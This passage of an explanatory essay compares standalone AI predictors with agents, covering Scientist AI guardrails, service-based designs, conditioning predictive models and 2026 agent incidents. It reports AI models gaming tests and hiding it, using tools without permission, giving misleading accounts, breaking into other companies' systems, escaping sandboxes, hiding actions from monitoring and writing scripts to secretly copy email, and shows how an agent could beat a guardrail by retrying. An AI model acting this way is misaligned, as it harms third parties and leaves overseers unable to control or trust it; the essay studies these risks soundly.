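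By Hubinger's test, the models that answered immediately look like predictors and those that reasoned first look like agents, but this is weak evidence about goals. Reasoning may help only because the model recalculates the sum, and a predictor of careful worked solutions would also do this. The task matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter that only had to go up by one each turn stayed accurate where the running total had failed.

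A coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues bears more directly on goals. The model had to complete a user's message that said a coin was about to decide its next task. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with the sides swapped, the model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The same model before its later training usually stayed near 50%.

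Counting only heads and tails, the model gave a fair coin a 99% chance of landing on the convenient side. This is a problem for anyone who wants a forecaster, whatever the cause, and the cause is harder to establish. The network might have preferences of its own, it might predict stories that go well for the Assistant, or the Assistant's traits might affect everything it writes. Outside conversations, such models otherwise behave much as they did before the later training. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file.

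*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The coin-flip result fits the form of this definition, since swapping the sides swapped the model's answer. But the word the model chose had no effect outside the text, so a system that just predicted stories that turn out well would also have passed.

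An AI's behaviour in one setting may also reveal little about its behaviour in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt call an AI "weakly predictable" in a changed environment if at least one of its possible actions is provably worse than another. An observer can then rule out that action, but may still have no idea which of the others the AI will take.

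### Long tasks and wanting

Soares argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that an AI able to complete long, difficult tasks will behave as though it wants things, meaning that it keeps returning to some target whatever obstacles it meets. A system that abandoned its target at every setback would never finish building a power station, so he regards success at such tasks and wanting as nearly the same thing. He adds that the target needn't be the one its developers trained it to pursue.

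The claim is hard to deny under this definition, but it leaves open which part of the system has the wants. Critics, including the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, pointed out that a model that can identify which action produces the most X may be equally able to identify which produces the most Y. Suppose a control loop queries a model after every setback for a way to get the power station built. The whole system keeps working towards that goal, but anyone can redirect it by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on wants that people can't control or test, so Christiano thought Soares had used "want" in two different senses.

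One participant compared the model to a calculator, which remains a tool even if the larger machine containing it is an agent. Another noted that a chess program plans well but does nothing to stop you from tipping over the board. *Decomposing Agency: Capabilities Without Desires* observes that people also plan for goals they don't have, for instance when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in. The essay treats goals and planning as separable parts of an agent, but says developers may find it hard to build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it some goals.

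An oracle would still have to do the difficult planning that a long task requires. One commenter thought an oracle could design a fusion plant and explain how to manage its construction without having goals of its own. Another replied that because the oracle couldn't watch the work and adjust, it would need to predict every obstacle, and so might have to plan as much as an agent or more. Asking the oracle again after each setback would reduce the planning needed up front.

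Some evidence links adaptability to success at long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports a correlation of 0.95 between models' scores on a simple test of adaptability and on SWE-bench, which tests them on fixing problems in real software. The result is preliminary, and more capable models would tend to do better on both tests whether or not they were goal-directed. Another of Soares's critics forecast that AI would write competitive novels by December 2025 without becoming generally goal-directed. The exchange stalled over how to measure whether such an AI was still "tool-like".

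Soares and Yudkowsky describe an example that is more awkward for the critics in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values or altering the tests, and users reported that it hid what it had done. No prompt had asked for this, so the surrounding system can't explain all of it. But the supplement attributes the behavior to training that rewards whatever passes, and fitting a forecaster to past data involves no such reward. A designer who wants only forecasts therefore probably takes on more risk by starting with a model trained to complete long tasks than with one trained only to predict text, even if both can only display output on a screen.

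## Designs that keep the predictor separate

Training a language model to continue human writing may teach it to imitate people's goals, and rewarding it for good answers and completed tasks may give it goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to replace both kinds of training. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a design called Scientist AI. They argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions open to it), and they want to build a system with plenty of intelligence but very limited goals and affordances.

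### Scientist AI

The system consists of a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories that could explain its data, and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data well. The inference machine answers questions by taking a weighted average of the theories' predictions. Suppose a drug company asks whether a new drug will damage a patient's liver. A theory with a weight of 0.8 implies a 2% risk, and a rival theory with a weight of 0.2 implies a 40% risk. The answer is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6%. A system that used only its highest-weighted theory would have answered 2%.

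The preference for short theories is also an argument against hidden goals. As in Solomonoff induction, longer theories start with less weight, so one that needs 10 extra bits to describe a scheming agent starts out 1,024 times less likely. But averaging over theories exactly is far too slow, so engineers would have to train a neural network to approximate it, and the penalty doesn't apply directly to that network. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to have so little spare computing power that secret planning would worsen its predictions elsewhere. This argument is plausible for elaborate plots but weaker for a simple bias.

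Engineers would rewrite Scientist AI's training data to stop it from imitating people. If 1,000 web pages claim that a supplement cures colds, an ordinary language model learns to continue such pages. Scientist AI would instead receive the fact that 1,000 pages made the claim, and would have to explain why. Perhaps the supplement works, or perhaps its sellers wrote the pages. A user could then ask how likely the supplement is to work, rather than what people write about it. The same treatment might help against attacks hidden in text, because the system would receive "ignore your instructions" as a record of what somebody wrote.

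Outside science and mathematics, though, nearly all the data are claims, so the system may get little practice at judging what is true. Bengio and colleagues answer in their 2026 paper that training would make the system consider the truth of each claim as one possible reason somebody made it. They assume truth will often be the best explanation, because one fact can explain many separate claims. They list requirements for rewriting the data but don't yet have a finished method, so this part of the design remains untested.

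The user gets a probability and an explanation, and can ask for more detail about any step. People or separate, inspectable code decide what to do next. The system could also propose experiments by estimating how much each would reduce its uncertainty, and scientists would carry them out.

The ban on training with the effects of published answers rules out some ordinary ways to improve a product, such as comparing customers' results with different versions. The predictor learns from new observations only at the next training run. It also keeps no memory of earlier queries, so a user with a long project has to supply the relevant history each time.

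### A predictor that can say no

Scientist AI's most immediate use would be as a guardrail, a check on the actions another AI proposes. Suppose an agent wants to install a software patch, an example from *AI Safety* (2026). The check described in the 2025 paper would work like this:

1. The predictor lists plausible interpretations of the safety rule, such as "don't disrupt the service".
2. It estimates the probability that the patch would violate at least one of them.
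3. If that probability is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the patch.

Considering many interpretations protects against a badly worded rule, but it also causes false alarms. If the predictor uses 20 interpretations, and each independently flags 1% of harmless actions by mistake, it will block 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of harmless actions.

A predictor used like this is no longer standalone, since its forecasts help determine what an agent does. It can only refuse plans, but the agent can still exploit its errors by trying again. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that submits 1,000 different harmful plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. With a limit of three attempts, the chance is about 0.3%. So the operator should probably send the case to a person after a few refusals instead of letting the agent keep trying.

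The 2026 paper applies a similar check to the predictor's own answers. It compares the chance of some harmful event *H* if the system releases an answer with the chance if it withholds it:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold})$$

*Q* is the predictor's probability, and logit(*p*) is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The system withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold.

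Suppose the threshold is 0.1. An answer that raises the risk from 1 in a million to 1.2 in a million has a Δ of 0.18, so the system withholds it. An answer that raises the risk from 50% to 52% has a Δ of only 0.08, so the system releases it, even though it adds 100,000 times as much risk. The rule is therefore better suited to preventing rare disasters than to decisions where the danger is already high.

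Small risks can also add up. If 100 answers each add 0.09 to the natural log-odds of harm and the effects accumulate, the odds rise about 8,100-fold, from one in a million to nearly 1%, without any single answer reaching the threshold. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a real deployment would need a limit on the total, and leave its design for later. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false for a hospital waiting for advice about a patient.

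### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

The guardrail relies on the predictor, so a predictor with hidden aims might approve its own harmful answers. The main theorem of the 2026 paper limits the chance that training produces a predictor that is dangerous even with the guardrail in place:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If a network's adjustable numbers were set at random many times and the resulting predictors were grouped by their score on the training objective, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

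The proof takes a few lines, so the dispute is about whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. For *R*, they imagine a predictor checking a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 important messages to each of them. If these 10,000 errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

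They offer that figure only as an illustration. The theorem doesn't require independence, but the number is so tiny because the illustration assumes it. A predictor with one mistaken belief, for example that flattery never harms anybody, could misjudge all 10,000 messages. Neither *C* nor *R* can be calculated directly in practice. Testers could show that *R* is large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training scores, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that *R* is small. The theorem therefore works better as a guide to what researchers should measure than as a guarantee.

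### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the design. It began with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Its backers included Jaan Tallinn, who corresponded with Karnofsky in 2011.

By July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero hadn't decided what its product would be. It aimed to start with a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models, and it might later build a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude.

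LawZero has published mainly research papers. One experiment on its research page tested whether language models notice interference with their internal activity. The researchers switched off part of a model's activity or added random noise to it during one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models tested, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off activity in this way during training, so a model that notices this might be able to tell training from use. A hidden optimiser would need to make that distinction, but the experiment doesn't show that any model does.

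The next stage needs much more computing power. Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors, which means training a predictor on the scale of the most advanced agents. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI. In September, it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, which will also pay for more researchers and an office in Berlin.

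The German and Canadian governments funded LawZero only partly for safety reasons. Germany's digital minister called the design an alternative to autonomous agents that might prove uncontrollable, but he and his Canadian counterparts also talked about technological sovereignty and jobs. The funding doesn't depend on customers preferring a predictor to an agent, but it does make LawZero dependent on governments. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* notes that LawZero has said it is a non-profit partly to protect it from government pressure.

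Bengio told TIME, in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, that people don't need agents to get the benefits of AI. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), he acknowledges that most leading laboratories still favour agents for the prospect of quick profits and lower costs.

### Many services instead of one agent

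Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a design that customers might pay for even if they don't care about safety. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he questioned the assumption that very general abilities have to belong to a single agent. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, is a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some of these services develop new ones, so the collection could keep gaining abilities.

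For example, a drug company could use one service to propose molecules, another to predict which are toxic and a third to plan laboratory work. Its staff would choose the disease, compare the results and decide which trials to run. Some services also act in the world, such as a delivery robot that takes a parcel to an address and then stops. The design therefore allows small agents, but none has to pursue the company's long-term goals.

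Drexler pointed out that a service can produce excellent advice without trying to get anyone to accept it. He also thought people could have several oracles check one another's answers. Engineers could train the oracles on different data, limit their memory and communication, and reward some for finding faults in the others' answers. These measures would make it harder for the oracles to cooperate on a deception, but they wouldn't help much if all the oracles learned the same mistake.

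The company gives up some of the advantages of an integrated system, because staff have to pass work between services and each handover can lose information. It also gives up a benefit seen in decision-focused training, where a predictor and planner trained together can compensate for flaws that neither could fix alone. A customer who tires of coordinating the services can also buy another service to do it. This preserves the design if the coordinator has a narrow task and a deadline, but if its task is to "run the company", the combined services become an agent.

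This design has the best commercial case of those here, because companies already buy software for separate jobs. But that case gives them little reason not to add the coordinator.

### Asking about a different world

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, proposes using a language model as a predictor, before developers train it to act. The user describes a situation, and the model predicts the text that somebody would observe there. To get help with AI safety, a researcher might give it the title and first lines of an excellent safety paper from 2035 and let it predict the rest.

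The model has to consider who would have written that paper. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that AI systems will be writing such papers by 2035. Because AI can write so much, suppose there would then be nine times as many papers matching the prompt as there would be if people wrote them. The probability that an AI wrote this one is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 9}{0.3 \times 9 + 0.7 \times 1} \approx 79\%$$

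If the model predicts a paper written by an AI that might be deceptive, even an honest prediction could contain that AI's deception. Asking for more brilliant work increases this risk if the model predicts that AIs will write the best papers.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding details to the prompt that make a human author more likely. The prompt could include news that every country had stopped building powerful AI years earlier, or be limited to work that good human researchers could do with more time. But the model may treat the news as probably fake. If it assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to such a halt and 1 in 1,000 to a fake report of one, then given the report, it should assign the halt a probability of only about 9%.

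The user therefore gives up the most advanced answers and has to word each question carefully enough to control what the model infers. The model also has to remain a predictor. Training it on conversations or long tasks can change which text it produces, so developers would need to keep and study a version from before that training.

Safety researchers have the clearest reason to want a separate predictor. Developers already train one as the first stage of making a chatbot or agent, so keeping a copy costs little. Most customers would have little use for it because they want an answer to their question, not a prediction of what someone in a carefully described world would write.

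### Cheaper agents, better checks

Any of these designs could help someone build the kind of agent its inventors want to avoid. Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper how to do this with Scientist AI. A user runs Tallinn's control loop by hand, carrying out each answer and adding the results to the next question. As LawZero spends more money on making its predictor accurate, it leaves less work for anyone who obtains a copy and wants to build an agent.

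Defenders answer that the same predictor can check agents, and that companies are building agents anyway. Bengio and colleagues suggest that people may eventually need a safe, superintelligent agent to defend them against a dangerous one. They want Scientist AI to help researchers find out whether such an agent is possible and how to build it.

The answer is convincing while the predictor is no more capable than existing agents. A malicious user could use one of those agents instead, so the predictor adds little danger and offers a new way to reduce it. But Bengio wants the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agents it monitors. If it becomes more capable than they are, it may be the best available component for a new agent. The risk also depends on how people access the predictor. LawZero could let people send questions to a predictor on its own computers, refuse dangerous requests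 and watch for loops, but it could not apply these safeguards to a copy that someone ran elsewhere.

A guardrail also protects people only from agents whose operators install it. A developer has a good reason to install one if it prevents expensive errors. If a $3 human review is worthwhile only when an error costs more than $5,000, an equally effective automatic check that costs three cents is worthwhile when an error costs more than $50. The check could cost much more than three cents if it needs as much computing as the agent's own work.

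False alarms reduce the incentive to use a guardrail. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful. A guardrail that catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones will stop nine or ten harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones each day. A bank might accept this for large payments, while a software company in a hurry might switch the guardrail off.

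Developers may have reason to pay an outsider for a judge instead of using a second copy of their own agent. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 tasks. If an independent judge misses 5% of these actions, one in 20,000 tasks causes harm. If the judge shares the agent's training and misses half, one in 2,000 does. An outside judge is also more credible to customers and insurers. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. If an insurer covered only agents with an approved judge, developers would have a reason to buy one even if they trusted their own tests.

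### Paying for restraint

Policy proposals could change these incentives by making autonomy more expensive. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposed strict liability for these systems, which would make developers pay for harm even without proof of negligence, and lighter rules for more limited tools.

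Suppose an agent would earn a company $10 million a year more than a standalone predictor, but has a 1% annual chance of causing $2 billion of damage, or $20 million a year on average. If the company expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, its expected cost is $2 million a year and the agent still looks more profitable. If it has to pay for all of it, it should choose the predictor. But a company with only $500 million can't pay more than that, so its expected cost is $5 million a year and the agent looks more profitable again. Liability would therefore work better with compulsory insurance, especially for small companies.

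Aguirre also wanted limits on the computing power used to train and run AI. These could slow the development of powerful agents, but they would apply to predictors too. Unless regulators made an exception, the limits might stop LawZero from training a guardrail as capable as the agents it has to check.

A rule about autonomy would have to cover what the model is connected to. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face ranked systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest, an agent writes and runs its own code. They argued that the risks rise with each level and opposed building fully autonomous agents. The same model can be used at either end of the scale, so a regulator would have to inspect the permissions, budget and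 approval steps around it, and a customer could change all of those after the inspection.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, contrasted useful AI tools with superintelligence and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Bengio signed the statement and has since urged companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable AI, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

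A halt would make Scientist AI's task easier, because the guardrail would no longer have to catch up with agents that keep improving. It would also weaken companies' main reason for rushing to give agents more freedom, the fear that a rival might do it first. But a ban on every superintelligent system would also cover superintelligent predictors, which Bengio and colleagues' plan eventually calls for. Subsidies avoid this conflict. The Canadian and German money makes a predictor cheaper to build without making agents more expensive, so it may well lead to a good guardrail that developers remain free to ignore.

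## How current AI systems combine prediction and action

Most of the agents that a guardrail would have to check began as predictors. A company trains a language model to predict text, trains it again to give the answers people want, and then connects it to software that carries out what it writes. In 2011, Karnofsky and Tallinn argued about a machine with a prediction function, a utility function and a last line of code that either reports or executes. Today's systems have some of these parts, mostly in places neither man expected.

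### Predicting text

In the first stage, called pre-training, the developer shows a neural network an enormous amount of text and adjusts it to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where *x_t* is the token at position *t* and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. If the network gives the correct token a probability of 50%, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At 5%, it adds 3.0.

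The finished network, called a base model, is a standalone predictor. It takes some text and returns a probability for every possible next token. It has no utility function, since the loss only measures how well it predicts text already written, and the developer stops calculating the loss when training ends.

Because a base model imitates people who have goals, it can supply actions even though nobody built a planner. For example, it can continue a programmer's log with the command the programmer would probably have typed next, and another program can run that command. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern writes that he had thought dangerous planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate agents after training only to predict text.

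### Rewarding answers

In the next stage, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. The usual formula turns the scores *r* of two answers into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 points more than B, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started:

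$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* the answer, π the model in training and π₀ the model before this stage. KL measures how far apart their probabilities are, and β sets the penalty for that distance. The best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model gives a vague answer 80% of the time and a helpful answer 20% of the time, and the helpful answer scores 1 point more. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the helpful answer's weight by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 65%. With β = 0.1, its probability rises to 99.98%.

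The original predictor is still a factor in this formula, but it isn't a separate part of the finished network that anyone could run alone. The 65% is now the rate at which the model gives that answer, rather than a forecast of what somebody would write. This change helps explain why such training can worsen calibration. A developer who wants the original predictor back needs a saved copy from before this stage.

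There is an explicit scoring function here, but it is part of the training software, and customers normally don't receive it. For programming and mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with a check on whether the code passes its tests or the answer is correct. The model may run code and read error messages over dozens of steps before it receives any reward, and its training at this stage already rewards the results of actions.

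### The loop around the model

The last stage is ordinary software, and a minimal version is very short:

```
history = request
repeat:
    step = model(history)
    if step is an answer:
        report(step)
        stop
    result = execute(step)
    history = history + step + result
```

Suppose a user asks a model to fix a faulty program. The model writes a command that runs the program's tests. The software runs the command and adds the error message to the history, and the model then writes a change to one file. These steps repeat until the tests pass.

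Karnofsky's Google Maps AGI had a list of actions, a predicted outcome for each and a function *U* that scored the outcomes. In this loop, the model goes straight from the history to the next step without any of these. It may first write out some reasoning about consequences, and some systems generate several candidate steps and use a scorer to choose between them, but both are optional. The goal is a sentence in the request, and anyone who can edit the request can change it.

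Switching a system between reporting actions and executing them still takes very little code. Many programming agents have a setting that makes them show each command and wait for approval before running it, and the user can turn this setting off.

The models also understood requests surprisingly well. Karnofsky's pseudocode assumed a function that captured what the user wanted, and Yudkowsky counted it among the unexplained parts. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares illustrated the difficulty with the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which fills a cauldron and then floods the room. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a LessWrong discussion held 11 years after Karnofsky's essay, one commenter argued that a robot running on a language model would fill the cauldron and stop if asked. Another attributed this to imitation, since a model that has learned from human writing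 treats "fill the cauldron" as a request for enough water, not for the greatest possible certainty that the cauldron is full.

Others in the discussion were less reassured. One pointed out that a model can also learn deception from human writing, and another that none of this helps if somebody trains a system to plan relentlessly for one simple goal. In 2026, agents that understood their tasks still exceeded what their developers had allowed, which gives the sceptics some support.

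### World models that stay separate

In robotics and simulation, engineers do build the predictor as a separate part. The closest match to Karnofsky's pseudocode is probably V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025. Meta's researchers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, so that it could forecast what would follow from a given movement. The user gives the robot a goal as a picture, and the planner looks for

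$$a^* = \arg\min_a \left\lVert P(a, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \right\rVert_1$$

The network condenses each camera image into a list of numbers. The list for the current image is *z*, the list for the goal picture is *z*_goal, and the predicted list after movement *a* is *P(a, z)*. The planner evaluates hundreds of possible movements, keeps the best ones, evaluates more like them, and carries out the best one it finds. It then takes a new picture and repeats the process.

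This is a full control loop with an explicit score. The robot successfully picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in roughly 65% to 80% of attempts. Choosing each movement took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a rival model that predicted whole video frames, so discarding detail made planning much faster.

Dreamer 4, from a DeepMind team, uses its world model for training instead. The team trained the model on about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, then let an agent practise by reinforcement learning inside the model's predictions. The agent learned to find diamonds, which can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without practising in the real game. It succeeded in under 1% of attempts, but earlier agents restricted to the same recordings had never found any.

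DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates a world from a text description and lets a user or an agent move around in it for a few minutes. DeepMind tested an agent in these worlds without giving Genie 3 the agent's goals, so Genie 3 only predicted what would follow from each action, as Karnofsky's two-line forecaster does. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo introduced a simulator based on Genie 3 to generate situations its cars rarely meet, such as a tornado. The simulator has no goals of its own, and Waymo's engineers use it to test and improve the cars' driving.

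| System | Can someone run the predictor alone? | Where is the score for outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Base language model | Yes, it is the whole system | There isn't one |
| Language-model agent | Only from a saved copy of the base model | In the training software |
| V-JEPA 2 robot planner | Yes | In the planner, while the robot acts |
| Dreamer 4 agent | Yes | In the training software |

Robotics developers keep the predictor separate partly because real robots are slow, expensive and easy to break, which makes practice in a simulator very useful. For office work, companies already have a model that proposes sensible steps, and building a separate simulator of the office would be extra work. Safety seems to have had little to do with either choice.

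### Predictors that stayed standalone

Some of the most successful AI systems still only predict. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI weather model into regular operation in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence, and a free database holds more than 200 million of its predicted structures.

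A weather service sends the same forecast to farmers, airlines and flood authorities, who want different things and control different equipment. The service can't change the weather, and it has no authority to close an airport or harvest a field. An agent would add little to the service's own work, and to act for the users it would need to know all their costs.

Protein structure predictors are standalone mostly because embedding them in agents would save little time. If a biologist studies a predicted structure for a day before three months of laboratory work, removing her from the process would shorten the project by about 1%. The laboratory work also tests the prediction, so a wrong structure usually leads only to a failed experiment.

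Users can still build these predictors into larger systems. BindCraft, a program for designing proteins, keeps altering a protein's sequence until AlphaFold predicts that the protein will stick to a chosen target. This search can easily find sequences that look good only because AlphaFold is wrong about them, so BindCraft checks its designs with a different version of AlphaFold. People then make the best designs in a laboratory. In the terms of 2011, BindCraft is a planning oracle that contains a standalone predictor.

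A predictor is more likely to end up in an agent when one organisation owns both the predictor and the equipment and sets the goal. In 2016, DeepMind gave the operators of Google's data centres a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment. Google already owned the equipment and had one measurable goal, to use less energy. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and by 2018 DeepMind had let the system control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, then chose the best combination within safety limits. The operators could take back control at any time.

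### Who wants agents

AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them, Soares and Yudkowsky argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Usage data support the point about users, who hand over more of the work as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in. (People who distrust the agent may stop using it, which would exaggerate the difference.)

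The *2025 AI Agent Index*, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found that nearly all ran on models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. An agent builder can therefore rent a predictor instead of making one, and write the loop that turns its predictions into actions, which keeps the cost of adding action low. The index found no published results from the developer's own safety testing for 25 of the 30 agents.

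Even cautious industries now use agents. All major US banks do, including in payments and wealth management, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). But the same banks had already been blocking outside companies' agents from making transactions in customers' accounts.

### What the agents cost

Training an agent to get past obstacles makes it more useful but can make it more likely to exceed its permissions. Suppose one agent stops at every obstacle and finishes 70% of its tasks. Another looks for a way around and finishes 85%, but does something unauthorised once in 10,000 tasks. If a finished task is worth $2, the second agent earns an extra 30 cents per task on average, so it is worth more overall if the average unauthorised action costs less than $3,000.

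OpenAI met this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help. *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (Origo, 2026) reports that OpenAI had designed it to work more independently and not give up easily. In tests, it tried to use a tool or service without proper permission and was more likely to give misleading accounts of what it had done. OpenAI shelved this version, though it may train later models from the same base.

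The misleading accounts are a particular problem for a customer who no longer approves each step, because she relies on the agent's own report. Armstrong also worried that a tool's summaries could mislead, but a person who reads one can still decide not to act on it.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to solve a cybersecurity test. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second halt in three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes an agent that found information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to. The harm was small because the information was already public, but an oracle given the same question would have shown its findings only to the user.

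The second pause lasted about six days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, after teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found flaws for the company to fix. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified the fixes.

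On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspected, but wasn't sure, that the behaviour came from a safety measure that trained the model to resist hidden instructions in text.

A developer has less reason to prevent a breach when another company suffers the damage, and a court can change that. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI kept testing advanced models although it knew its safeguards were deficient, and that the company's internal investigation found at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits. OpenAI disputes the allegations and says the whole industry faces similar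 risks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

So far, these drawbacks have led companies to restrict their agents' actions rather than go back to standalone predictors. Sources told Reuters that banks were limiting how long agents could work and which systems they could enter, and were keeping passwords from them. Banks also have to record what an agent did and whether a person approved it. No bank had suffered an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, but one source said the attack had made banks more hesitant to adopt the newest models.

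### Karnofsky's forecasts

Karnofsky was mostly wrong about how anyone would build the prediction function. Engineers trained networks whose methods they still only partly understand, instead of copying the human method. They also did not need the perfect simulation of the world that he thought trial and error would require. Written text was a good enough substitute for much of it, and a computer can check code or a mathematical answer without simulating anything else.

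Karnofsky was right that many useful narrow systems would come before a general one, as AlphaFold and the weather models show. He was also right for a while that tool AI would be the default. GPT-3 and the first version of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, only displayed text and left any action to the reader. But within about four months, OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to outside services. A participant in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought that Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate.

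His weakest forecast was that people wouldn't connect software to anything that acts until they were very confident it was safe. AI laboratories have been less cautious than that. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports his forecast, but it came only after less capable agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

Karnofsky more accurately predicted how people would give up control. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he suggested that a tool could gradually gain autonomy in collecting data as its owners dropped particular steps of human review that had proved unnecessary. He offered this as a reassuring alternative to designing a friendly utility function, but it also accurately describes how tools become agents. Google's operators did much the same with their cooling system, and experienced users of programming agents do it now.

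The first group to switch on a powerful system has not won outright, though Karnofsky expected it to. Several companies have released models of similar ability within months of one another. None has a large enough lead to relax, so Tallinn's argument about rivals applies.

### Tallinn's forecasts

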